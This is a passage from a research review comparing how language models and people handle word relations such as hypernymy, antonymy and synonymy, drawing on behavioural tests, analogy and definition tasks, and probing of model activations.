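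The human answers came from 48 crowd workers, with four answering each sentence, as in the comparison with WordNet. Cao and colleagues pooled the workers' answers and ranked them by frequency, and ranked the models' words by probability. They ran each sentence that needed an article with both "a" and "an" and combined the results according to how common each article is in English.

The answer key came mostly from WordNet. It covered every sense of a word and accepted hypernyms and hyponyms up to two steps away, so *fruit* and *colour* were both correct for *orange*. Some earlier tests treated these as two separate questions, so a model that knew both could score at most 0.5.

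The simplest measure, soundness, is the share of sentences for which the top answer is in the key. For "a robin is a kind of a", a top answer of *bird* scores 1 and *song* scores 0. Completeness is the share of the key's words that appear near the top of the list.

Symmetry applies to antonyms and synonyms. An antonym pair such as *day* and *night* passes if each word is among the top five answers for the opposite of the other.

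Distinguishability measures whether the right kind of word comes before the wrong kind. Suppose that the sentence is "a wall is a part of a", for which *building* and *house* are correct. *Arch* would be a part of a wall, and *partition* is a more general word for one. One list reads *building, house, arch, partition*, and another reads *building, arch, partition, house*. Both have the same soundness, but only the first keeps the relations apart. The score is

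distinguishability = (average position of the wrong relation's words) − (average position of the correct words)

where a position is a word's rank divided by the length of the list, and negative results count as 0. In the first list, the correct words have an average position of 0.375 and *arch* has 0.75, so the score for telling wholes from parts is 0.375. In the second list the correct words average 0.625 and *arch* has 0.5, so the score is 0.

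Six relations give 30 such comparisons, because mistaking parts for wholes is a different error from mistaking wholes for parts. Cao and colleagues counted the comparisons that scored above a threshold and averaged that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, antonyms | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | about 0.30 for most |
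| Completeness, other relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, antonyms | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Relation pairs told apart, of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

The weakest model, the smaller BERT, told 7.5 pairs apart. Each count is averaged over all thresholds, which gives the same result as adding up the 30 scores. The 21.3 for people therefore corresponds to an average score of 0.71 per comparison, and the models' range of 7.5 to 12.3 corresponds to an average of 0.25 to 0.41. People scored above 0.5 on all 30 pairs, so the 21.3 doesn't mean that they failed on nine.

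### Which relations the models confuse

BERT and RoBERTa tended to give antonyms whatever relation the prompt tested. After "an answer is similar to a", people wrote *response*, *reply* and *solution*, while five of the six models ranked *question* first. Cao and colleagues suggest antonyms stand out in text because they often appear together, as in "day or night".

The two Llama models had a milder version of this problem, mainly with sentences meant to elicit a synonym. They were worse at telling hyponyms from hypernyms and synonyms, with scores below 0.20. People also confused synonyms with hypernyms and hyponyms, as in the 1984 sorting experiment, but much less than the models did.

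Results also depended on whether models had to name hypernyms or hyponyms. The best Llama model beat the best BERT or RoBERTa model by 0.07 on soundness for hypernyms but trailed by 0.10 for hyponyms, although it was more than twenty times as large. Cao and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" from text often can't answer the same question when it starts from B. A model could therefore reliably name *animal* for *dog* and still do badly when it has to list animals.

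### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The crowd workers were told to type single nouns, while the models had no instructions and merely continued a sentence. Llama 3 70B ranked *but* above *question* as a continuation of "an answer is similar to a", which is more a misunderstanding of the task than a mistake about synonyms. Judging only the next word also penalises sensible continuations. "A robin is a kind of a small bird" is good English, but a model that puts *small* first scores 0.

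Some of the wordings are odd. One of the four prompts for hyponyms was "my favorite dog is a", and one for synonyms was "a dog is similar to a", which *wolf* completes at least as well as *hound*. Cao and colleagues averaged over all the wordings, but they also report each model's score on its best wording.

| Relation | Llama 3 8B, best wording | Llama 3 70B, best wording |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
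| Synonymy | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Hypernymy | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Hyponymy | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With the best wording, models nearly match people on antonyms, where people averaged 0.90. Llama 3 70B also matches people on symmetry, with 0.92 for antonyms and 0.66 for synonyms. Picking the best wording after seeing the results favors the models, but people's scores did not clearly depend on the wording. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap for hypernyms and hyponyms, where even the models' best scores fall below people's lowest average for any relation.

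The answer key is another weak point, because it lacks about 12% of the answers people gave and about half of the different words they used. For instance, people and models both answered that a professor is part of a *university*, which was counted as wrong. Models shared 0.31 to 0.51 of these missing words per sentence with people, which Cao and colleagues describe as few. But people gave only about one per sentence, so the models produced at least a third of the sensible answers that the key lacks. The missing words still can't account for most of the gap between models and people, because they count as wrong for people too. Every model gave a list with no word from the key more than 22% of the time, compared with 3.8% for people.

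The most serious limitation is the models' age. BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 3 from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison with current instruction-following models.

### Direct questions to newer models

Even very small recent models do well when the question is direct. *Cross-modal* tests, which combine images and text, first need a language model that knows the categories, so the team behind *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) checked this in text alone for animals such as dogs, koalas and giraffes. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had F1 scores of 78.5 and 88.5 out of 100, against 46.7 for always giving the commonest answer. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

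F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In these questions, models had to recognise a hypernym they were shown, and the categories were familiar, so the result doesn't show that the models could produce hypernyms for rarer words.

Further training can improve these results. In *Large Language Models for Creation, Enrichment and Evaluation of Taxonomic Graphs*, Moskvoretskii, Nikishina and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on tens of thousands of WordNet examples and tested them on four kinds of task: listing a word's hypernyms, placing a new word in a hierarchy, building a hierarchy from a list of terms, and judging whether one word implies another, as *tiger* implies *big cat*. The trained model beat earlier specialised systems on 11 of 16 tests and came second on four more.

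For the tests, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a training set that shared no entries with the test material. The model therefore had to apply what it learned to words it had not practised on, which would be difficult if its original training had taught it little about what those words mean. The extra training may mostly have taught it which of several reasonable answers matches WordNet. The result shows what a model can learn to do, but not how Mistral or Llama would answer without the extra training.

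Models can also separate taxonomic similarity from thematic relatedness, the two dimensions that the merging test is about. Xiao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-Turbo score word pairs separately on each. They first checked the method on the same 659 human-rated pairs that they had used to test Wu–Palmer similarity. Scores that the models gave straight away had an average correlation of 0.818 with people's. When the models first wrote a short reason, the correlation rose to 0.854, and one score leaked into the other roughly half as much.

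The prompts defined both scales and included worked examples. Without the examples and the detailed scoring guide, the correlation was still 0.839, so the models needed little help to understand the distinction. However, scoring on a scale is easier than listing hypernyms, and the human ratings have been public since 2016, so some of them may have been in the training data. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't tell a category relation from an association. The explanation for the merged networks has to be something about those two models or how the researchers questioned them.

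### Relations inside analogies

An analogy tests a relation without naming it. Someone who completes "flower is to tulip as dog is to" has to notice that a tulip is a kind of flower and then find a kind of dog, such as *beagle*. *Leash* is associated with *dog*, but it would be a wrong answer because a leash isn't a kind of dog.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 846 analogies that people had already completed. An earlier project had sorted the relations in 588 of them into 20 types, including kind (*flower* and *tulip*), synonymy (*car* and *auto*) and contraries (*old* and *young*). Each model answered every item 40 times. A few hundred people then rated, from 1 to 7, how closely the relation in each completed second pair matched the relation in the first, without reference to WordNet.

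Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to those of people. The advantage was small, from 0.08 of a point for Gemma 3 to 0.18 for GPT-5-mini, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.13 and the larger of two Qwen3 models at 0.15. The smaller Qwen3 model did about as well as people. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, because people also gave many less common answers that were poor. Some of those may come from haste or boredom, which don't affect a model.

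The models' answers were most like people's for category relations and opposites, where the models did roughly what people do. For opposites, the two groups' ratings were almost the same. In at least one case, some people fell back on a category when the question asked for a different relation. Given "backdrop is to vista as documentary is to", which asks for the thing a documentary shows, they answered *film*, which is what a documentary is. The models answered *reality*, which raters scored 5.6, against 3.8 for *film*.

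Analogies give the solver a worked example of the relation, unlike a bare request for a hypernym. The items also come from datasets that are more than ten years old, but Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that the models copied their answers, because many of the answers differed from anything people had written.

### Definitions in both orders

Models look worst in the newest test. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, gave 17 models two definitions without the words they define. For *bird* and *animal*, these might be "an egg-laying creature with feathers" and "a living thing that can move about". The model had to choose the relation between them from five labels: hypernym, hyponym, antonym, whole or part. Cao and colleagues then swapped the definitions and asked again. A model got credit only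 if both answers were right, so one that called *animal* a hypernym of *bird* also had to call *bird* a hyponym of *animal*.

A definition describes only one sense of a word, whereas *day* can mean the opposite of *night* or the 24 hours that include it. Using definitions also prevents a model from relying on having often seen the two words together. Each of the 3,069 pairs appeared in every combination of English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. The scores below are F1, from 0 to 1, averaged over the languages.

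| Model, without worked examples | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Part and whole | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Small classifier trained on the task | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Random guessing | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

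No model averaged above 0.5, and only eight of the 17 beat random guessing. But the averages are low largely because of the part-whole relation, which is not one of the four category relations. The best model scores 0.72 on both antonymy and hypernymy.

The antonymy scores are also lower because F1 penalizes models for wrongly calling other pairs antonyms, and only 78 of the 3,069 pairs are antonyms. For example, a model that gets 60 of the 78 right and wrongly calls 60 of the other pairs antonyms has found 77% of the antonyms and made a mistake on 2% of the other pairs. Its F1 score is only 0.61. On average, the 17 models got 50% of antonym pairs right in both orders, and 73% when the prompt included five solved examples.

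For hypernymy, the models on average labelled 22% of pairs correctly in both orders and 39% in only one. In about two thirds of the cases where only one order was right, the model gave the same label both times, as if a bird were a kind of animal and an animal a kind of bird. These answers violate the asymmetry that separates a category relation from an association. The averages include several small models that did badly at everything, and one that almost never produced a valid answer, so they overstate how often a strong model makes this mistake. Still, the weakness fits Cao and colleagues' July 2026 finding that models' activations encoded the properties of hypernymy only moderately well.

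Some of the test's difficulty was unrelated to category knowledge. The models had to answer with a single digit without reasoning first, although giving a short reason had helped in scoring similarity and relatedness. The five solved examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's hypernymy score from 0.72 to 0.51, though they should have made the task clearer. The model's knowledge of birds and animals can't have changed between the two prompts, so the test partly measures sensitivity to format. Replacing technical terms such as "hypernym" with plain descriptions made no difference in a trial with one model.

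The test also has no human scores, so 0.72 could be well below people's level or close to it. People might struggle to tell a whole from a hypernym when they see only two dictionary definitions, and in the 2024 comparison they also had some trouble separating hypernymy from part and whole relations. The trained classifier only partly substitutes for a human baseline, because it was trained on other pairs from the same dataset and could have learned patterns specific to WordNet.

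### Words with no good answer

Every question in these tests has an answer. Cao and colleagues offered no "none of these" option in the definition test, and analogies always have some completion. The tests therefore don't show whether models recognize when a word has no antonym. The two models in the network study invented the antonym *table* for *chair*, but no one seems to have published a test of this problem on current models. The nearest evidence concerns hyponyms.

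Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list as many kinds as they could of everyday things, such as dogs, pasta and sunflowers. Some of the 187 things have many familiar kinds and others almost none. At least a tenth of participants named each of 31 kinds of dog, but only one kind of sunflower was named that often. The researchers then gave the task to eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and checked whether each answer appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian text.

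| Model | All answers found in the collection | Foods | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 98% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 86% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 79% | 42% |

So nearly half of Mistral's answers, and more than a third of the smaller Llama's, were expressions that may not exist. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama made up names by analogy with real ones. It produced a "white Scotch fir" and a "red California fir" from the red fir and the Douglas fir, and a 13-armed candelabrum from the five-armed one. An expression missing from the collection could still be real, especially a specialised plant name, but firs like these are not real.

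Models tended to invent more kinds in categories where people named fewer. People named the most kinds of food and models invented the fewest, while plants were at or near the opposite extreme on both counts. This supports the suspicion that small models make up answers when they lack real ones, and it shows that the made-up answers aren't always associations. "Red California fir", for example, is a false hyponym, but it has the form of a real one, and nobody would give it in response to *fir* in a free-association task.

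Inventions of this kind can't have caused the merger, because Abramski and colleagues deleted every word that is not in WordNet. Their filter would have removed the 13-armed candelabrum but kept *table* as the opposite of *chair*. The wrong links left in the models' category networks therefore use ordinary words, which people and models also give as associations. The filter may have made the two networks look more alike than the models' full answers would have made them look.

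## Can the relations be read from a model's activations?

A model's activations are more direct evidence of what it encodes than its answers, which depend on the prompt, the temperature and the researchers' filters. In 2026 two teams trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models whose networks merged. One team's probe correctly identified each of the four category relations at least 74% of the time. The other team's probe scored only 0.10 to 0.25 higher on those relations than a probe given random numbers. Differences in design explain much of this gap. But neither team compared category relations with association, the comparison that matters for the merging test.

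### How a probe works

Researchers start with word pairs whose relation they know, usually from WordNet. They feed the words to the model, record the activations at one layer, and split the pairs into a training set and a test set. Without changing the language model, they train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the relation between the words in each training pair, such as "hypernymy" or "antonymy", from the activations. If the probe does well on the test pairs, the activations must carry some information about the relation.

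A common choice is logistic regression. If x is the activation for a pair of words, the probe gives each relation r a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score(r) = wᵣ · x + bᵣ

P(r) = exp(score(r)) / Σₛ exp(score(s))

The probe learns only the weights wᵣ and bᵣ. Researchers keep probes this simple because a large neural network used as a probe might work out the relation by itself, and its success would be weak evidence about the language model.

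Measuring the cosine between the vectors for two words requires no training, but the cosine is high for opposites such as *hot* and *cold*. It is also the same in both orders, because u · v = v · u, so it can't show which of *robin* and *bird* is the hypernym.

Distance between vectors can also fail to identify synonyms. Cao and colleagues, in their July 2026 study of relation geometry, describe a 2021 experiment in which Marcos Garcia put different words into the same sentence. In "we're going to the airport by coach", *coach* means the same as *bus* but not *bicycle*, so its vector should be closer to the one for *bus*. In BERT, the synonym was closer in fewer than half of such cases. The shared sentence may have made all the vectors similar.

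### Words that the probe has seen before

A probe can also score well without learning the relation. If the training examples of hypernymy include dog–animal, cat–animal and horse–animal, a probe could learn that any pair ending in *animal* is hypernymy. It would then label sparrow–animal correctly, but it would also label leash–animal as hypernymy. Researchers call this lexical leakage, because words from the training pairs reappear in the test pairs. Levy and colleagues warned about it in 2015, when they found that classifiers for hypernymy tended to learn which words are typical hypernyms.

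*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) measured how much familiar words matter in BERT. The probe received the vectors for two words, along with the vectors' difference and product, and had to predict whether one word was a hypernym of the other. Half of the pairs were true, such as *skyscraper* and *building*. The false pairs were hard because they used a wrong category of the same broad sort. For example, *vehicle* is wrong for *skyscraper*, but vehicles and buildings are both objects.

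The probe was 93% accurate when the hypernym had appeared in its training data with other words, and 58% accurate when both words were new. Guessing would give 50%. Older word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers, also reached 58% on new words.

A probe that received only the hypernym's vector scored 48%, so the hypernym's identity alone does not explain the 93%. More likely, the probe learned which activations go with each category in its training set, such as vehicles or birds. BERT's activations therefore carry information about membership of the categories used in training, but the probe found no general "is a kind of" relation that it could apply to a new category. There were only nine categories in all, so the probe might have missed a general relation even if BERT had one.

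To prevent leakage, researchers now often split the data by word. If *body* and *leg* appear in a training pair, then *body*, *bodies*, *leg* and *legs* can't appear in any test pair. Both 2026 studies of Llama did this.

### Llama with both words in one sentence

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and two much smaller, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. They took 1,000 pairs for each of the four category relations from WordNet and added 1,000 random pairs with no relation, such as *dog* and *table*. About two thirds of the pairs were nouns, and the rest were verbs and adjectives.

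They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", for a total of 15,000 examples. For each sentence, they averaged the activations across all tokens at a given layer. They then trained a logistic regression to choose among five labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average of layers |
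|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random pairs | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The four relations had the same order of difficulty in every model, and accuracy rose with model size. The best-layer figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the layer by its score on the test pairs. But the averages are also high, and the information was spread over the middle layers with no sharp peak.

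Llama's activations therefore clearly distinguish the four relations that the network study pooled, with antonyms almost perfectly recognisable.

Diera and Scherp also compared cosine similarities among synonyms, antonyms and random words, presented without the sentences. In GPT-2 and Llama, the averages were almost the same for every combination. In Pythia, a modest difference at the input disappeared in later layers. Since random words scored about as similar as synonyms, the cosine was probably no longer measuring meaning. Earlier research had found that a few dimensions with unusually large values can distort such measures while having little influence on the model's behavior. The comparison didn't include hypernyms or hyponyms, but cosine similarity couldn't have shown which word in a pair was more general.

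To test direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the two words in the sentence. A pair that the probe should call hypernymy in one order should be hyponymy in the other. For Llama, accuracy on hypernym pairs fell from 0.88 to 0.81 after the reversal, and accuracy on hyponym pairs fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Random pairs stayed at 0.91. (The hypernym and hyponym scores before reversal are higher than those in the table, presumably because the reversal test used three kinds of pair and not five.)

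A probe that ignored word order would give both orders of a pair the same label. If it were right on 89% of the pairs in one order, it could be right on at most 11% in the other. Scores of 0.65 and 0.81 therefore show that Llama's activations carry a good deal of information about direction.

Diera and Scherp conclude that the models encode hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy, since reversal hurt performance more on hyponym pairs in all three models. But reversing a hyponym pair makes "hypernymy" the correct answer, so the 0.65 may instead mean that the probe had trouble recognising hypernymy. That would fit the main test, where hypernymy was harder than hyponymy.

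### Interventions on the probe

Diera and Scherp next looked for the parts of the activations that carry the relations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. Researchers hope that individual features have clearer meanings than the individual numbers in an activation. Diera and Scherp trained a probe on these features, ranked them by the size of the probe's weights for each relation, and selected the top 256 for Llama, less than 1% of the dictionary.

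They then added a relation's features to random pairs, to see whether the probe would favour that relation, and set those features to zero in pairs that had the relation, to see whether the probe would stop detecting it.

| Relation | Rise in share of random pairs given this label after adding its features | Share of true pairs that lose the label after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
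| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

These figures are for Llama. Adding features raised the share by at most 0.09 in GPT-2 and 0.25 in Pythia. Changing 256 randomly chosen features in Llama had less than a tenth of the effect, so the selected features matter to the probe.

Hypernymy was easy to add and harder to remove, which Diera and Scherp take as a sign that many features encode it redundantly, while hyponymy depends on fewer. The two relations differed little in lost labels (0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy). They differed more in the margin by which the probe preferred the correct relation to the next best one, which fell by 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy on a standardised scale.

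All of these effects are changes in the probe's verdict, and Llama didn't generate any text in the experiment. Some effect was close to guaranteed, because the probe's score is a weighted sum and Diera and Scherp chose to remove features with large weights. For example, if the score for antonymy is 3a + 2b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are the strengths of three features, removing the first two will lower it a lot. The experiment shows that a small set of features is enough to change the probe's verdict, but not that Llama uses those features to answer *cold* when someone asks for the opposite of *hot*. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this and limit their claims to the probe.

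The count of changed labels also leaves out the "random" label, so a random pair could count as a switch to antonymy even if the probe still gave "random" the highest probability.

Changing the wording lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy across layers. It fell by 25 percentage points when Diera and Scherp tested the probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", and by 17 points on the two words alone. At the best layer, accuracy was 0.92 on the new sentence and 0.74 on the words alone, compared with 0.84 on the original sentences. So the relation can still be read at some layers under a new wording, but a researcher would need to know which layers to look at.

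### Llama with the words kept apart

In July 2026, Cao and colleagues tested whether the relation between two words is already present in their separate vectors. They took nouns from SemCor, a set of articles in which annotators have marked each word's WordNet sense. They recorded the model's final-layer activation for each noun in its sentence, and paired only nouns from different sentences. An earlier study had recovered distances in WordNet's hierarchy from BERT's activations for words that shared a sentence, and Cao and colleagues suspected that sharing a sentence had given its probe a shortcut.

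Their probe is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the vector for one word, a matrix for the relation, and the vector for the other word:

z(r) = e_wᵀ Wᵣ e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors for the target word and the related word, and Wᵣ is the matrix that the probe learns for relation r. The probe turns the scores z(r) into probabilities as logistic regression does.

Unlike the cosine, a bilinear score can depend on the order of the words. Suppose, in an invented example with two-number vectors, that *dog* is (1, 0) and *animal* is (1, 1), where the second number stands for how general the word is. Let the matrix for "the second word is a hypernym of the first" be

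| | | |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0 | 1 |
| row 2 | −1 | 0 |

The score for *dog* then *animal* is 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, and the score for *animal* then *dog* is 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. The cosine is 0.71 in either order.

Geometrically, the matrix assigns each target word a direction in the space of activations. The probe works for a word such as *dog* if its hypernyms lie further along that direction than other words do. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether each relation has its own region around a word.

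They tested six relations (the four category relations plus the two directions of part and whole) and added 500,000 random pairs with no link in WordNet. As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each label is. They subtracted the control's F1 score from the real probe's.

| Relation | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | F1 above control | Right in both orders, above control |
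|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Synonymy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Whole | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Part | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated | 0.62 | 0.46 | – |

On hypernymy, hyponymy and both part–whole relations, Llama did better than ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, and LLaDA, a model of Llama's size that works differently. On antonymy, Llama did no better than fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. FastText scored 0.16 above control. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because antonymy depends heavily on the particular words, as with *rise* and *descend*, and fixed word vectors preserve word identity well.

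The last column of the table shows whether the probe captures the direction of a relation. A pair passes only if the probe gives the right relation in one order and the reverse relation when the words are swapped. Before subtracting the control, Llama passed on 25% of hypernym pairs. Synonyms and antonyms should keep the same relation after the swap, but almost none of those pairs passed.

To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues ran the probe, which was trained only on direct links, on links two to nine steps long. Llama's score stayed more than 0.10 above control for two to six steps, then declined, and fell below control at nine. Their example of a gym suggests that the score falls because more distant words share less context. "Gym" and "building" appear in similar sentences, because people are inside both and towns contain both, but "gym" has little context in common with "object", which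 is several steps above "building".

They also removed information from the activations to see what the probes relied on. To hide a word from Llama, they used the activation of the token just before it. To remove the context, they disrupted the model's attention, which lets it draw on the other words in a sentence. Hiding the word lowered Llama's hypernymy score by 0.17 on average, and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. For indirect hypernymy, disrupting the context raised the score by 0.07. Llama's information about a word's category seems to come mostly from the word itself rather than the sentence around it, as we would expect of knowledge about kinds.

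Cao and colleagues treat the low scores as possible evidence against the idea that word meaning can be learned from contexts alone. But their probe can find only one form of encoding, and they say the relations might be present in another. They make no claim about how well the models perform on tasks that need the relations.

### Why the results differ

Llama seems to encode antonymy almost perfectly in one study and barely at all in the other. The most important difference is whether it processed the two words together. In Diera and Scherp's sentences, Llama had already read *hot* when it reached *cold*, so the activation for *cold* could include the result of comparing them. Cao and colleagues gave the probe two vectors that Llama had computed in unrelated sentences, so the probe had to make the comparison itself. Llama may be able to work out a relation when it reads both words but not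 store it in the vector for each word, which would make the two results compatible.

The bilinear probe's low score on antonyms may also be partly due to its size. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a logistic regression with five labels has about 20,000 weights. The bilinear probe needs seven matrices, each with 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. The data included only 137 pairs of antonymous senses, although these appeared in about 95,000 combinations of sentences. A probe that large could easily fit its training words and generalise badly to new ones.

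The measures are not comparable either. Diera and Scherp used equal numbers of each relation and reported accuracy. Cao and colleagues reported F1 on data in which about 3.5% of the pairs were antonyms. F1 tends to be low for rare labels, and it was low for antonyms in the test with paired definitions. For example, a probe that finds 80% of antonyms and wrongly labels 5% of other pairs as antonyms has an F1 for antonymy of 0.80 when there are five equal classes, but about 0.50 when only 3.5% of pairs are antonyms. Cao and colleagues also subtracted the control's score, while Diera and Scherp had no comparable control in their main test.

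Some of Diera and Scherp's scores may also reflect clues other than the relation itself. Adjectives have no hypernyms in WordNet, so a probe that detects two adjectives can rule out hypernymy and hyponymy. The researchers matched the overall mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives to WordNet's, but they don't report the mix for each relation. Spelling could help too, since the filters they describe would keep a pair such as *happy* and *unhappy*. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, which removes the part-of-speech clue. A fair comparison would run both probes on the same nouns, once with the two words in one sentence and once with them apart.

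### Dog and animal against dog and leash

Both studies use random pairs as the contrast to the category relations. A probe can separate *dog* and *animal* from *dog* and *table* just by detecting that dogs and animals are associated, as are dogs and leashes. The probes also had to tell the relations apart, which requires more than detecting association. But every associated test pair also had one of the listed relations, so we don't know how either probe would label *dog* and *leash*.

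Some results suggest that general relatedness is the easiest thing to read from a model's activations. In Cao and colleagues' results, Llama's highest score by far was for unrelated pairs, and part-whole, which is not a category relation, scored about as well as hypernymy. Researchers could easily check this with their existing probes by taking pairs from the free-association norms that have no short path in WordNet and measuring how often the probe classifies them as hypernyms.

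Testing one relation against another is not new. *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation* (Baroni and Lenci, 2011) introduced BLESS, a set of word pairs labelled by type of relation, with controlled random pairs added. The labels let researchers see which relations a system's vectors favour, as well as whether the vectors separate related words from unrelated ones.

Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) directly compared category with theme in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*. They were studying whether marking the rhythm and intonation of speech helps small models learn, so they trained BERT-style models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to what a child hears. Each test item had a target word and three options. For *cat*, the options were another animal, the thematically related word *milk*, and an unrelated word. They averaged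 each word's final-layer activations over up to 30 excerpts of speech to or by children, then checked which option was closest to the target by cosine similarity.

| Model trained on ordinary text | Same category beats unrelated word | Same category beats thematic word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 100 million words | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Guessing would give 0.50 in both columns. Across all eight models, including those trained on speech sounds, the same-category word was closer to the target than the unrelated word was 60% to 86% of the time, but closer than the thematic word only 49% to 61% of the time. If the test had used only random pairs, the text model with 100 million words would have looked quite good at categories. The comparison with thematic words shows that *milk* was nearly as close to *cat* as another animal was.

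The test is small, with 300 items drawn from only about 30 target words, and each model was trained once. The larger text model has about 92 million parameters, so it is not a guide to current systems or even to Llama 3.1 8B. In the triplet experiment by Linhardt and colleagues, larger models erred in the opposite direction, with *rat* closer to *cat* than *meow* was, but only in hand-picked examples.

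*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) draws a similar contrast at the level of whole pairs. It uses 3,600 pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, divided equally among taxonomic, part–whole and functional relations. Functional pairs, such as *stove* and *cooking*, are close to what this report calls thematic. A logistic regression on BERT's activations chose the right type for 79% of the test pairs, compared with 33% for guessing.

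Gawin then asked whether pairs with the same type of relation had similar activations. If they did, the activation for *dog* and *animal* would be closer to that for *rose* and *flower* than to that for *stove* and *cooking*. The correlation between closeness and shared relation type was only 0.04. After Gawin trained BERT further on the classification task, the correlation rose to 0.77 and accuracy to 90%. Gawin concludes that BERT organises pairs by relation only after being trained to do so.

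The value of 0.04 shows that relation type isn't the main thing that makes two activations similar, which is unsurprising because pairs also differ in topic. A probe can still find the relation by ignoring most of the activation, and in Diera and Scherp's experiment the probe succeeded where cosine similarity failed. We would expect a rise like the one to 0.77 from any training that pushes three labelled groups apart, so the rise shows little about what BERT had learned from text.

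The 79% may also be inflated by leakage, because Gawin kept test pairs out of the training set but doesn't report doing the same for single words. Accuracy fell to about chance when Gawin shuffled the labels, but this check can't detect leakage because shuffling also destroys any link between a particular word and a label. Functional pairs may also contain verbs or activities more often than the other pairs do, which would make them easier to spot.

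A larger model, Pythia 12B, seems to distinguish similarity from relatedness even in its input embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up for each token before any further processing. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares distances between these vectors with human ratings, using one set of word pairs chosen for similarity, such as *car* and *truck*, and another chosen for relatedness, such as *car* and *road*. The correlation was 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

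Pythia's embeddings matched similarity about as well as the older vectors did, but reflected relatedness much less. We would expect the opposite if a model trained on text could represent only association. The result doesn't show that the embeddings encode hypernymy, because similar words can be co-hyponyms, like *car* and *truck*. Later layers may add the associations that the input embeddings lack. The separation between similarity and relatedness is also incomplete. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered a language model's input vectors and found that some clusters contain members of one category, such as body parts, while another contains *spacecraft*, *galaxies*, *solar* and *physics*, which share a topic.

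Relatedness in these ratings is also broader than thematic relatedness. Xiao and colleagues point out that many benchmarks count any two words that share contexts as related. Their 659 word pairs, which people rated for both similarity and thematic relatedness, would make a better test. Researchers could train one probe on Llama's activations to predict the similarity ratings and another to predict the thematic ratings, with no words shared between training and test. If each probe predicted its own rating well and the other poorly, Llama would encode the two separately, even though its networks merged.

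## Does a category hierarchy show up in the geometry of a model?

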